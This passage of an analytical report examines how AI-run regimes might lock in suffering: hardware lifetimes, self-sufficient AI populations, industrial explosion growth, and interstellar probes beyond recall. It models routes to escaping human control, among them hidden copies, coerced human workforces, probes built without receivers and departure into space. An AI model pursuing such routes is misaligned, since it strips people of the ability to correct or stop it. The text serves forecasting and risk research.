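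The chips that run AI also fail often, though a failure does not always mean a dead chip. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware faults caused 78% of them. They estimate that a job with 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting the same machine fixed 73% of failures in a study of 256 GPUs, but only 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance. Training is also especially vulnerable to failures, because one failed GPU usually stops the whole job, whereas a finished model can run on a few servers while others fail.

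Some faults are hard to find because a machine returns wrong numbers without setting off an alarm. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took several days.

People disagree about how long the chips last. A popular claim that heavily used GPUs last three years at most comes from an anonymous source quoted on social media, according to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. Better evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. According to *SSH-Net* (2026), 4,220 of Titan's 19,319 GPUs, or 22%, had one of the two main types of failure, both of which often led to replacement. GPUs at the top of each cabinet failed sooner because they were farthest from the incoming cold air.

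Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, and Fortune (2026) compares buying GPUs to restocking a supermarket. Amazon expects to use its chips and servers for five to six years and its buildings for more than 30. A regime without competitors could run old chips until they broke.

Servers can also run reliably without human maintenance. In 2018, Microsoft sank 855 of them in a sealed container in the North Sea and left them unattended for just over two years. Only six failed, according to ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*, and Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that they failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. But the trial was too short to show how the servers would have aged.

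Suppose a regime stockpiled 100,000 chips and 5% of the working chips failed each year. About 600 would still work after a century, and about one after 225 years. If older chips failed faster, the stockpile would run out sooner. Stockpiling could therefore help a regime survive decades of strikes, but it could not keep the regime running for the millions of years that error correction could preserve its data.

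### Data can outlast the machines that use it

Ordinary storage has a similar problem. Hard drives and magnetic tape wear out within decades, so archivists must keep copying their contents to new media. Glass could last far longer. In February 2026, a Microsoft team reported in *Nature* that it had stored data inside glass with very short laser pulses. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) puts the capacity of one 2-millimetre-thick plate at 4.84 terabytes, enough for about two million books.

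The team's ageing tests suggest that the data could remain readable for up to 10,000 years at 290 °C, and probably longer at room temperature. The tests did not cover mechanical stress or chemical corrosion, either of which could destroy a plate much sooner. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* reports that the method now works in the cheap borosilicate glass used in kitchen cookware. The project's director told Physics World that archives need media that can survive "benign neglect".

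A regime could store its founding AI this way. One model that Salpekar and colleagues mention had two trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 4 terabytes and fit on a single plate. A few dozen plates in dry caves on different continents might preserve a goal for longer than any government has lasted.

But an AI stored on a glass plate can't pursue a goal until it is read and run on working chips. Reading the plate takes a camera, precise optics and, for the borosilicate version, a machine-learning program to interpret the image. If all this equipment wore out, nothing could act on the regime's goal, although the plate would still record it. Someone might rebuild the equipment centuries later and revive the goal, but any suffering that depended on working machines would have stopped in the meantime. For that suffering to continue, something would have to keep replacing the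 hardware.

### Cotra's milestone: AI that could survive without people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed the milestone of a *self-sufficient* AI population, which includes this ability. Such a population is a set of AI systems and the physical equipment they need that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

With today's technology, this would require robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch chips onto the wafers with lithography machines. They would also have to construct buildings for the chips and power plants to run them, while maintaining everything already in use, including themselves. To keep growing, the AI population would eventually need new science, because it would run short of familiar materials and energy sources. It might also have to protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage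 power grids.

Having the necessary skills would not be enough if people still did the work. An AI that could run power plants, for example, might not be able to build and deploy robots fast enough to replace the human workers after they died. Cotra expects companies to automate quickly once they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

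She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She means that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep living, growing and evolving for centuries.

A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes how automated research could lead to this. She expects that, within a couple of years, AI systems will be able to make at least slow progress in AI research without people. About two years after that, losing the AI would hurt research more than losing the people, and within another year human researchers would only hinder the work. The resulting systems could learn mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking from far less data than current AI needs. Making AI without people would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in charge of enough places.

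Lock-in would not require everything in Cotra's definition. A regime could do without growth and much of the new science if it was content to stay the same size. It could use older chips that are easier to make and keep some people alive to work for it. But to last for millions of years, rather than the centuries in Cotra's forecast, it would have to replace every mine and factory many times.

### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

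Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, is much more sceptical. He debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2026. Lee gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

His main evidence is how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon. Ten years ago, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had software that handled 99% of situations, but the last 1% took far longer than people could predict. These cases are less informative if AI becomes much more capable than the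 software those vehicles and robots used, as Cotra expects.

Lee thinks the bodies of current humanoid robots are too crude. A human hand has a great many touch sensors, and robots that can dance still have trouble picking things up without crushing them. Cotra thinks poor brains hold robots back more than poor bodies.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports her with examples of people working through simple machinery. Since the late 1940s, operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms, and amputees have farmed and welded using hooks with two rigid fingers. These examples show that a skilled mind can do a lot with a bad hand, but not that it could do every job in a chip factory. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

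He puts more weight on reliability and repair. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

If a robot works for *T* hours between breakdowns and each repair takes *H* hours of robot labour, including making the spare parts, then repairs use *H*/*T* of all the work the robots do. At 20 hours per repair and 100 hours between breakdowns, that share is a fifth. If each repair took more than 100 hours, the number of working robots would fall even if they did nothing but repairs.

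The same problem affects whether anyone would buy the robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If it wore out after one week, it would have done only about $5,000 worth of work. Repair records for humanoid robots would be some of the most useful evidence on this point, but neither Cotra nor Lee cites any.

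Another dispute is about tacit knowledge, meaning skills that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge. AI companies already want chips faster than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can expand production. She also expects AI to become good enough at learning to start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error. But an AI population cut off from human help could learn this way only while its existing chips lasted, and many of them would fail if learning to make new ones took several decades.

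Lee also points to jobs scattered across the world, such as logging, climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cables. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there for the other 1%. He expects companies to keep pairing specialised robots with people who carry parts and fix breakdowns, because this will usually be cheaper than buying humanoids. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these leftover tasks. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because their training was broad.

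Binder argues that a few tasks left to people would hardly slow the economy. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This argument is reasonable for growth but doesn't apply to lock-in, because the people doing that one task could still refuse to work.

AI might instead bypass the whole industrial chain. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines. These might eventually copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. A reader of *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) suggested on the forum LessWrong growing large working animals out of something like fruit flies, whose total mass can double in one to three days.

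Living things repair and copy themselves without worldwide supply chains, so this is possible. It is much less clear whether AI could soon design an industrial version. Lee notes that people have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects, but are nowhere near building one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks matching the human body in this way might take decades.

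Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. A rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would make Lee think he was wrong. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, Cotra would move her forecast for the robot route later. But if specialised robots advanced quickly while companies built few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people were still essential, whereas Cotra would count any automation of chipmaking or power generation as progress.

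### How many people the machines would need

AI might be able to run a society through human workers well before it could survive without them. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces and would need little expertise, because AI would tell them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

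Cotra asked whether a few thousand such people might be enough, working alongside millions of robots. Lee first guessed tens of millions. He later said he did not know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions, but he was confident it was more than thousands. He argued that if only a thousand human bodies were necessary, AI could use robots instead, even if they broke down every week and constantly had to be repaired or replaced.

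Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track this number over time. Nobody has measured how fast it changes. A fall from 10 million to 1,000 would take about 13 halvings, which would mean about 13 years if the number halved every year, or about 40 if it halved every three years.

The size of this workforce would affect how easily it could refuse to work. A regime would struggle to guard tens of millions of people at mines, ports and power lines around the world, but it could keep a few thousand in closed compounds watched by machines. As Cotra points out, once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, an AI takeover might need only a small group of coerced people or willing defectors.

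AI that knew how to do the job could also spot deliberate mistakes. But such a workforce would last at most one lifetime unless the regime raised new workers. If it forced them to work, it would have to enslave each new generation.

### The industrial explosion

Machines that could build more of themselves could increase their numbers as well as replace what broke. Davidson and Hadshar call the accelerating growth that might follow an *industrial explosion*. Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* First, AI directs human workers. Next come autonomous replicators, such as robot factories that build more robot factories. In the last phase, atomically precise manufacturing, machines assemble products with control over individual atoms. They also discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, though limited natural resources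 could keep such growth from lasting long.

Binder's estimate of growth under fully automated production is slower and easier to check. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each uses. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it made every input it needed, including robots to replace its workers. With American production methods from 2017, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

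A version with a single product shows how this works. Let *b* be the value of the equipment and buildings needed to produce $1 of output a year, and let *a* be the share of output that goes on materials and on replacing worn-out equipment. If the economy reinvests everything else, its growth rate is

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b*

and it doubles every 0.69/*g* years. With invented values of *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.7, output doubles in just under a year. If people consumed so much that only 5% of output was left to invest, doubling would take almost ten years.

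According to Binder, Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building factories faster would be pointless without workers to staff them. Robots would remove that limit, and he finds that an economy reinvesting only half its output would then double every 20 months.

The start would be slower, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Electricity generation, which needs a lot of expensive equipment, would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, partly because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery. He thinks scarce resources would slow growth but not stop it. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so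 even large increases in its cost would make little difference. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Binder's calculation takes for granted much of what Cotra and Lee dispute. He assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, and argues that such AI could also operate robots well enough to replace people in industry. The government's tables show how much steel and machinery an industry buys, but not what its workers know about keeping the machines running. If Lee is right about chip factories, the real economy might stall for lack of a few kinds of knowledge that account for almost none of the spending in the tables. Binder does not forecast when AGI will arrive and says nobody knows whether it will be 2030 or 2050.

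Governments could also ban the build-out, though Binder doubts that a ban would hold, because any country that allowed the robots would become far richer and better armed than its neighbours. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as one that started two years later. A regime with this lead could become much harder for outsiders to defeat, and it would no longer need its citizens' taxes.

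Growth at this speed could also turn limited cruelty into an s-risk. Ten doublings multiply output by about 1,000. If a regime's workers were digital minds that could suffer, and their number grew in line with output, abuse that started small could affect about 1,000 times as many minds within 10 to 20 years.

### From ten thousand robots to a hundred million

Specialised robots are already common in some industries. Amazon has deployed more than a million in its warehouses, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Humanoid robots are still rare. Cotra says about 10,000 are made each year and that they are not yet very useful. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for around $13,500, according to Binder, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

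Lee says replacing human workers would take on the order of 100 million or a billion robots. Suppose companies build 10,000 humanoids in 2026, production then doubles at regular intervals, and none wear out.

| Time for production to double | Total passes 100 million | Total passes 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2033 | 2035 |
| 1 year | 2039 | 2042 |
| 2 years | 2050 | 2056 |

The starting number matters little, since producing 20,000 robots in 2026 would bring each date forward by only one doubling time. Wear also matters little while production is doubling every year, because most of the robots are new. If each robot lasted five years, about 97% of all those ever built would still be working. Once growth stopped, maintaining a fleet of 100 million would take 20 million replacements a year for as long as the regime lasted, or more than 5 billion a year if each robot lasted only a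 week.

Lee expects that going from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years. If the number of robots doubled every year, reaching that scale would also take less than 20 years, so he and Cotra may disagree more about when mass production can begin than about how fast it would go. Cotra thinks existing humanoids might already be good enough for smarter AI to use. Lee's 10 to 20 years start only when somebody builds a robot with good hands and a durable body, and each year before then would make every date in the table a year later.

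## When expansion into space would put an arrangement out of reach

People can fly almost anywhere on Earth within a day or two, so those who learn of an atrocity can at least try to stop it. Even a radio signal would take years to reach a settlement around another star. If the settlement's machines could maintain themselves and their goals did not drift, people elsewhere might have no practical way to change what happened there.

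Nobody can build such a settlement yet. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is leaving the Solar System at about 17 kilometres a second. At that speed it would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star.

### Recall and pursuit

Suppose a probe leaves Earth at 0.8 of the speed of light, and ten years later people on Earth decide that it should not have gone. It is already 8 light years away (a light year is the distance light travels in a year). A recall signal gains on it by 0.2 light years each year, so the signal takes 40 years to reach the probe, which is then 40 light years from Earth. A pursuing craft at 0.9 of light speed takes 80 years and catches it at 72 light years.

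If the probe travels at speed *v*, the pursuer travels at speed *u* (both as fractions of light speed) and the delay is *D* years, they meet at a distance in light years of

*d* = *uvD*/(*u* − *v*)

Setting *u* to 1 gives the distance for a signal. The formula ignores the time each craft spends speeding up.

| Speed of the probe | Delay | Signal reaches it at | Pursuer at 0.9 of light speed catches it at |
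|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 10 light years | 11 light years |
| 0.8 | 1 year | 4 light years | 7 light years |
| 0.8 | 10 years | 40 light years | 72 light years |
| 0.8 | 50 years | 200 light years | 360 light years |
| 0.99 | 10 years | 990 light years | Never |

A signal can recall a probe only if the probe is built to respond, and designers who wanted to prevent a recall could leave out the receiver. Then only a pursuer or someone already at the destination could stop the probe.

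Pursuers might also have too little time to catch a probe before it arrives, because the nearest star is only 4.2 light years away. The probe in the example would get there in about five years, before anyone had decided to recall it, and the pursuer would arrive more than nine years later. If the probe's machines doubled in number every year, there would by then be over 500 for each one that landed.

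Outsiders would also be slow to learn of any cruelty and to respond to it. If a settlement 40 light years away began torturing digital minds, the news would take 40 years to reach Earth, and a force travelling at 90% of light speed would take another 44 to get there. For a settlement 70,000 light years away, on the far side of the galaxy, the total would be about 148,000 years.

Negotiation would also be slow, since two civilisations 100 light years apart would wait 200 years for each reply. Anders Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that humanity will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and might first want to work out some things that should hold for all its descendants. DiGiovanni applies this to s-risks, arguing that if people settle space before reflecting together on moral questions, the resulting civilisations may be too far apart to cooperate on reducing suffering.

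Distance only prevents correction from outside. A remote settlement could still reform itself, suffer a revolt or break down.

### Reaching other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate what it would take to send probes to every galaxy that humanity could still reach. They wanted to show how puzzling it is that nobody has seen aliens. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that any task people can perform can be automated.

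Each probe carries a *replicator*, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and whatever else it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it has a mass of 30 grams. Their inspiration is the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would need 500 years to copy itself.

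The power comes from a *Dyson swarm*, many solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels, mine the planet and launch the material into space, where half of it becomes collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Although each batch takes five years to process and put in place, the machines dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four.

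The swarm captures a third of the Sun's output. Fixed launchers use this power to accelerate the probes, losing half of it in the process. The probes carry rockets only for braking.

| Braking rocket | Speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in range | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
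| Nuclear fusion | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

A group that only wanted to escape could send one probe to one star. The table below compares the energy needed for one launch with the energy the world uses in a year, about 600 exajoules. It assumes a fusion rocket for braking and the same launch losses.

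| Replicator | Speed | Energy, as a period of present world use | Time to the nearest star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 0.5 | 8 hours | 8 years |
| 30 grams | 0.8 | 3 years | 5 years |
| 500 tonnes | 0.5 | 16,000 years | 8 years |
| 500 tonnes | 0.01 | 3 days | 420 years |

Energy would therefore not be a major obstacle for a civilisation with tiny replicators. If the replicators were heavy, a small group would have enough energy only for a slow departure, and others could still reverse it for a long time. For example, if a probe left at 1% of light speed, a pursuer that set out ten years later at twice that speed would catch it only 0.2 light years from the starting point.

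### Dust, braking and replication

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. At 0.99 of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They assume that a probe can survive one such impact but nothing larger. They calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they plan on 40.

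The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. Ten times as many dangerous particles would raise it from 31 to 31<sup>10</sup>, or roughly 800 trillion. The calculation also assumes that each probe has a cross-section of only one square centimetre while it coasts. A 15-tonne probe as dense as water would have to be a needle 150 kilometres long to fit. Better shielding might allow a wider probe, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out to keep the estimate cautious. Space inside a galaxy is dustier than space between galaxies, so they suggest probes might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way.

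Braking has a similarly steep cost. If *w* is the speed of a rocket's exhaust as a fraction of light speed, the ratio of the probe's starting mass to the mass that arrives is

((1 + *v*)/(1 − *v*))<sup>1/(2*w*)</sup>

For a fusion rocket, *w* is about 0.084. To stop from 0.8 of light speed, the probe must then weigh about 450,000 times as much as the replicator it carries, which is nearly 14 tonnes for a 30-gram replicator. If the exhaust were 10% slower, the probe would be about four times as heavy. A magnetic sail, which would brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field, might avoid the need for most of this mass.

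The launcher would itself be a huge project. Even if an electromagnetic gun accelerated its payload at a million times Earth's gravity, it would need a barrel about 6 million kilometres long, roughly 16 times the distance to the Moon, to reach 80% of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as alternatives that don't need a barrel.

However, all of this depends on a self-replicating machine, and nobody has built one of any size. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) calls the nature of such a system largely conjecture. It predicts a collection of different robots that can replicate only as a group, and criticises the habit of imagining a single machine that copies itself like a bacterium. Such a collection would probably have a mass much closer to 500 tonnes than to 30 grams.

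*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) is more sceptical still. It predicts that astronauts will supervise factories on Mercury, Mars and the asteroids, and suggests that a fully robotic factory might come only in the very distant future, after people have already surrounded the Sun with collectors. If people have to guide the work throughout, they can also stop it. Armstrong and Sandberg instead have automated factories building the collectors.

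*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) argues for starting on Mars rather than Mercury because Mars is easier to reach and has better surface conditions, even though collectors at Mars's distance from the Sun would need at least 15 times the area for the same power. The choice of planet would affect the schedule more than whether the swarm could be built, since any site works if the machines there can build more of themselves.

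Copies could also change as they spread. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites warnings from the physicist Frank Tipler that the program controlling such probes might "go into business for itself", and from Christopher Chyba that probes might evolve to prey on one another. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the probes go straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, so every colony would be at most a few generations of copies from the original. A cruel goal would therefore have fewer chances to change than in the long chains of colonies that Hanson has modelled.

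### Satellites are still within reach

Companies already plan to move large amounts of computing into space. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch a constellation of up to a million data-centre satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

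Musk has promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that Google and a start-up, Starcloud, have each operated an advanced AI processor in orbit, and that Blue Origin has applied to the FCC with its own plan. On 1 December, Nvidia unveiled a version of its newest computing platform, redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

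The plan is nevertheless "almost entirely unbuilt" (Live Trading News, *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, 2026, an investors' article). The licence requires 100,000 satellites by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040 (Voice&Data, *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites*, 2026). To get from the first target to the second, SpaceX would have to launch about 365 satellites a day for three years. Its present network has just over 11,000. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that Amazon's rival satellite business suggested the deployment could take centuries.

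Cost is another obstacle. Computing in orbit costs far more than on the ground, according to Rick Ward, whose company OrbitsEdge makes small computers for satellites (Saxena, 2026, *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*). Launching a million two-tonne satellites would cost $3 trillion at $1,500 a kilogram and $200 billion at $100 a kilogram. Rockets were also in short supply in late 2026. A Vulcan rocket failed on 15 November and destroyed 40 Amazon satellites, and SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches from Florida had paused for at least six weeks.

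Satellites can get rid of heat only by radiating it away. Saxena says this takes about 1,200 square metres of panel per megawatt of computing. At the planned average of 175 kilowatts, each Starmind satellite would need about 210 square metres.

Even the full constellation would still depend on Earth. Its chips would come from factories on the ground, and it would exchange data with users through SpaceX's Starlink network. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year to keep a million working. Governments could stop those launches, take over the control centres or, as a last resort, shoot satellites down.

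Moving data centres into orbit does remove one way for people to refuse them, since a town can't withhold planning permission from a satellite. On 3 November, voters in ten US states backed restrictions on building data centres, and satellite executives told Saxena that this strengthened the case for space. But a regime could not use Starmind to escape human control unless it also controlled the launch sites and chip factories.

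A better sign of approaching independence would be machines in space that make their own replacements from local material. Asteroid-mining companies such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars, far less than such an industry would cost.

### When a departure could become irreversible

Armstrong and Sandberg treat AI and self-replicating machines as plausible within the next few millennia. They say a civilisation could begin sending probes to other galaxies within decades of having these machines, but they give no calendar date.

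*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the most specific forecast. It predicts that work on a Dyson swarm will start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AGI arrives, and take between 20 and 60 years. That implies completion between about 2055 and 2120. The writer based the range partly on an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model and describes it as a subjective opinion.

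One reader who disagreed with the post pointed out that a colony of a billion kilograms that doubled every month could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years, if heat and other limits did not slow it down. Another had the opposite objection. They thought most of the necessary technology did not exist, and compared the gap to that between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory.

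Probes could leave before a swarm was complete. With 30-gram replicators, today's energy supply could already launch a probe at half the speed of light, so a fast departure would need only the replicator and the launcher. If superintelligent AI designed tiny replicators early, a departure might come near the start of the industrial explosion. With 500-tonne replicators, the same launch would take about 15 years of the world's entire energy supply, even after ten doublings had made that supply 1,000 times larger. In that case, a fast departure would probably come at least a decade or two after the industrial explosion began, and people would have to produce much of the energy in space to avoid overheating the Earth.

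Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) says that widespread settlement might become possible soon after AGI. That timing fits the small-replicator case much better than the large one, and no experiment has yet shown which case is more realistic.

The decisive moment might come before anyone leaves the Solar System. In the Dyson swarm model that *3 stages of competition* uses, a $500 million investment in collectors grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival that started four years late would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. One reader doubted that a rival would wait so long, since any country with the technology would know how far a delay would set it back. The post also estimates only a 20% chance that a builder could keep such a project secret, and even then not for long.

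### Could the first settlers keep their territory?

If the first group to reach a star could always defend it, whatever it did there might continue for as long as the group wanted. Forethought thinks such a defence is plausible for technologically mature civilisations. An attacker would have to aim across light years, and the defenders could put up protective dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wanted.

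Old information would also handicap the attacker. From 100 light years away, an attacker sees where its targets were a century ago, and a laser beam takes another century to arrive. By then, any target that had changed course at random would be somewhere else. An invasion fleet could adjust its aim on the way, but it would have to brake in full view of defenders who could draw on the industry of a whole star system.

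But planets and large solar collectors follow predictable orbits, and a laser beam cannot be detected before it hits. Space has no mountains or fortified borders to protect the side that waits, which could favour whoever strikes first. A young settlement would also be much weaker than a mature one, so a pursuer who arrived within a few years might still win.

Defence would be harder against an attacker that wanted only to destroy. Outsiders trying to end a cruel regime might not need to conquer its territory if they could wreck the machines that caused the suffering. But wrecking the machines could also kill the victims, and the regime could use them as hostages. Defenders lose most of the advantages of distance within the Solar System, where light travels between planets in minutes or hours.

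Armstrong and Sandberg describe another way to stop people escaping. A dominant group could send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe, where they would wait and prevent anyone else from building. This could stop a sadistic group from finding an empty star system. It would also give whoever programmed the probes control over everyone who came later, possibly forever.

### Does settlement raise or lower expected suffering?

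Settling space would allow far more beings to exist, and some of them might suffer. *3 stages of competition* describes a race to other stars as a failure of civilisation, because it could lead to conflict, wasted resources and s-risks. In the post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone argues that most of the galactic threats he lists would spread by themselves or have unlimited range, so distance would not protect anyone from them. A reader replied that a civilisation with backups in many places could restore what it lost. Backups would help much less against a population of cruel machines, because they could not undo suffering that had already happened, and the machines could have backups too.

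Dividing space among many groups would make it more likely that at least one of them was cruel. If 100 isolated civilisations each had a 1% chance of locking in great suffering, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. If a single civilisation controlled the same territory, the chance would be 1%, but the suffering would affect the whole territory. The expected amount of suffering would be the same in both cases. Division would be worse if groups threatened one another, or if a united civilisation would have noticed and corrected its mistakes.

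The strongest reason for settlement is that someone else might go first. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* notes that AI systems controlled by governments, companies or police forces might stay on Earth because their owners have no mandate or wish to settle space. A hostile AI could then seize resources in space and use them to overpower the systems on Earth.

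Governments have a reason not to settle distant space, since they would lose control of the colonies. They could instead send machines to bring energy and material home. But even if most governments held back, one capable group could still leave, so an agreement to delay settlement would need a way to detect and stop launches. Enforcement would be easiest while every launcher was still within the Solar System, though the power to enforce such a ban could also help a tyranny last.

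## Putting the dates together: when the window could open and close

For most of the conditions, the earliest serious forecasts fall within about ten years. Sceptical forecasts fall in the second half of the century, if the sceptics give a date at all. Few people hold every view in either column of the table, because someone can be sceptical about robots and optimistic about software.

| Condition | Earliest serious forecast | Sceptical forecast | Which lock-ins need it |
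|---|---|---|---|
| Goals that do not drift | Some time after AGI, perhaps soon after (Finnveden and colleagues) | Perhaps never, because complex systems decay (Hanson) | Every lock-in that depends on agents to run it |
| Agents that can run an institution | 2030 at 25% odds (AI safety leaders) | 2050 (the Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | Every lock-in that has to survive human refusal to work |
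| Copies that people cannot easily remove | February 2027, hidden inside an AI company (Cotra) | No date | Only those that people would otherwise switch off |
| Enforcement without human cooperation | Early 2030s for officials, 2033 for much police work | About 2050 for officials, later for police and soldiers | Only those with opponents able to end them |
| Hardware that machines maintain and replace | 2031 possible, 2036 more likely than not (Cotra) | 2076, with a 10–20% chance of never (Lee) | Every machine-run lock-in that has to outlast its first equipment |
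| Departure into space | Soon after AGI (Forethought) | The very distant future, with no date | Only those that outsiders would otherwise stop |

The enforcement dates come from forecasts about jobs in general, because the forecasters did not ask about police or armies. Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that a different definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

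### How takeoff speed changes the gaps

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the time between AI doing nine in ten knowledge jobs and clearly surpassing the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance of less than a year, a 50% chance of less than four years, and a 75% chance of less than ten. The author also expects ordinary human-level AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so superhuman systems would exist while many workplaces were still adopting much weaker ones.

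The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from an earlier point, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, until AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. One of the group's forecasters thinks this is quite unlikely to take five years or more, once AI also speeds up the design and production of chips. To allow for delays that no model includes, the forecaster makes a quarter of the simulated takeoffs last at least six months.

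A faster takeoff does not shorten every gap equally, because AI can speed up research much more easily than construction. Suppose a condition needs *R* years of research at today's pace and *B* years of building, and AI makes research *k* times faster. The condition is then met after

*R*/*k* + *B* years

Suppose, using invented numbers, that making an AI system's goals last takes 20 years of research and 1 year of building, while machine police take 4 years of each. Without any speed-up, machine police arrive after 8 years and lasting goals after 21. If research goes ten times faster but building does not, lasting goals come first, after 3 years, and machine police follow after 4.4.

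The reversal depends on AI speeding up both kinds of research equally. Nobody can write a simple automatic check for whether a system will still have the same goals in a thousand years, and current AI does worse on work that it cannot check. If AI made research on goals only three times faster, lasting goals would take almost eight years and still come after machine police.

### A fast history and a slow history

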